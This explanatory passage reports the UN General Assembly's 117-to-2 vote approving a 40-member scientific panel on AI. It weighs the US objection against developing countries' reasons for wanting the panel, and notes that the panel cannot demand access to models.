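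The UN General Assembly approved the 40 members of its scientific panel on AI by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. American allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did Russia and China, according to WTOP's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026). The other 72 of the UN's 193 members did not vote. The United States had asked for the recorded vote and objected to the panel's existence, as Digital Watch reports in *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. Its diplomats argued that the UN was exceeding its mandate and that authoritarian governments could influence such bodies. Uruguay, speaking for a large group of developing countries, regretted the call for a vote.

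The American objection has some basis. Governments that censor their own citizens helped to appoint the panel and will presumably vote on the next one in 2029. A member who had embarrassed many of them might struggle to be reappointed. A later law could give the panel's assessments legal force, as with the American testing institute's guidelines. But the panel can't regulate anyone, and a government that rejects its findings can ignore them. Developing countries also have a good reason to want the panel, because few of them can test frontier models themselves. Without it, they would depend on what companies and richer governments chose to tell them.

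The panel cannot demand access to models, so it too depends partly on what companies disclose. Most of the leading developers are American, and the US government opposes the panel. A Kenyan hospital that wants to know whether a new model can break into its records system may therefore get a careful summary of published research, but no independent test of the model.
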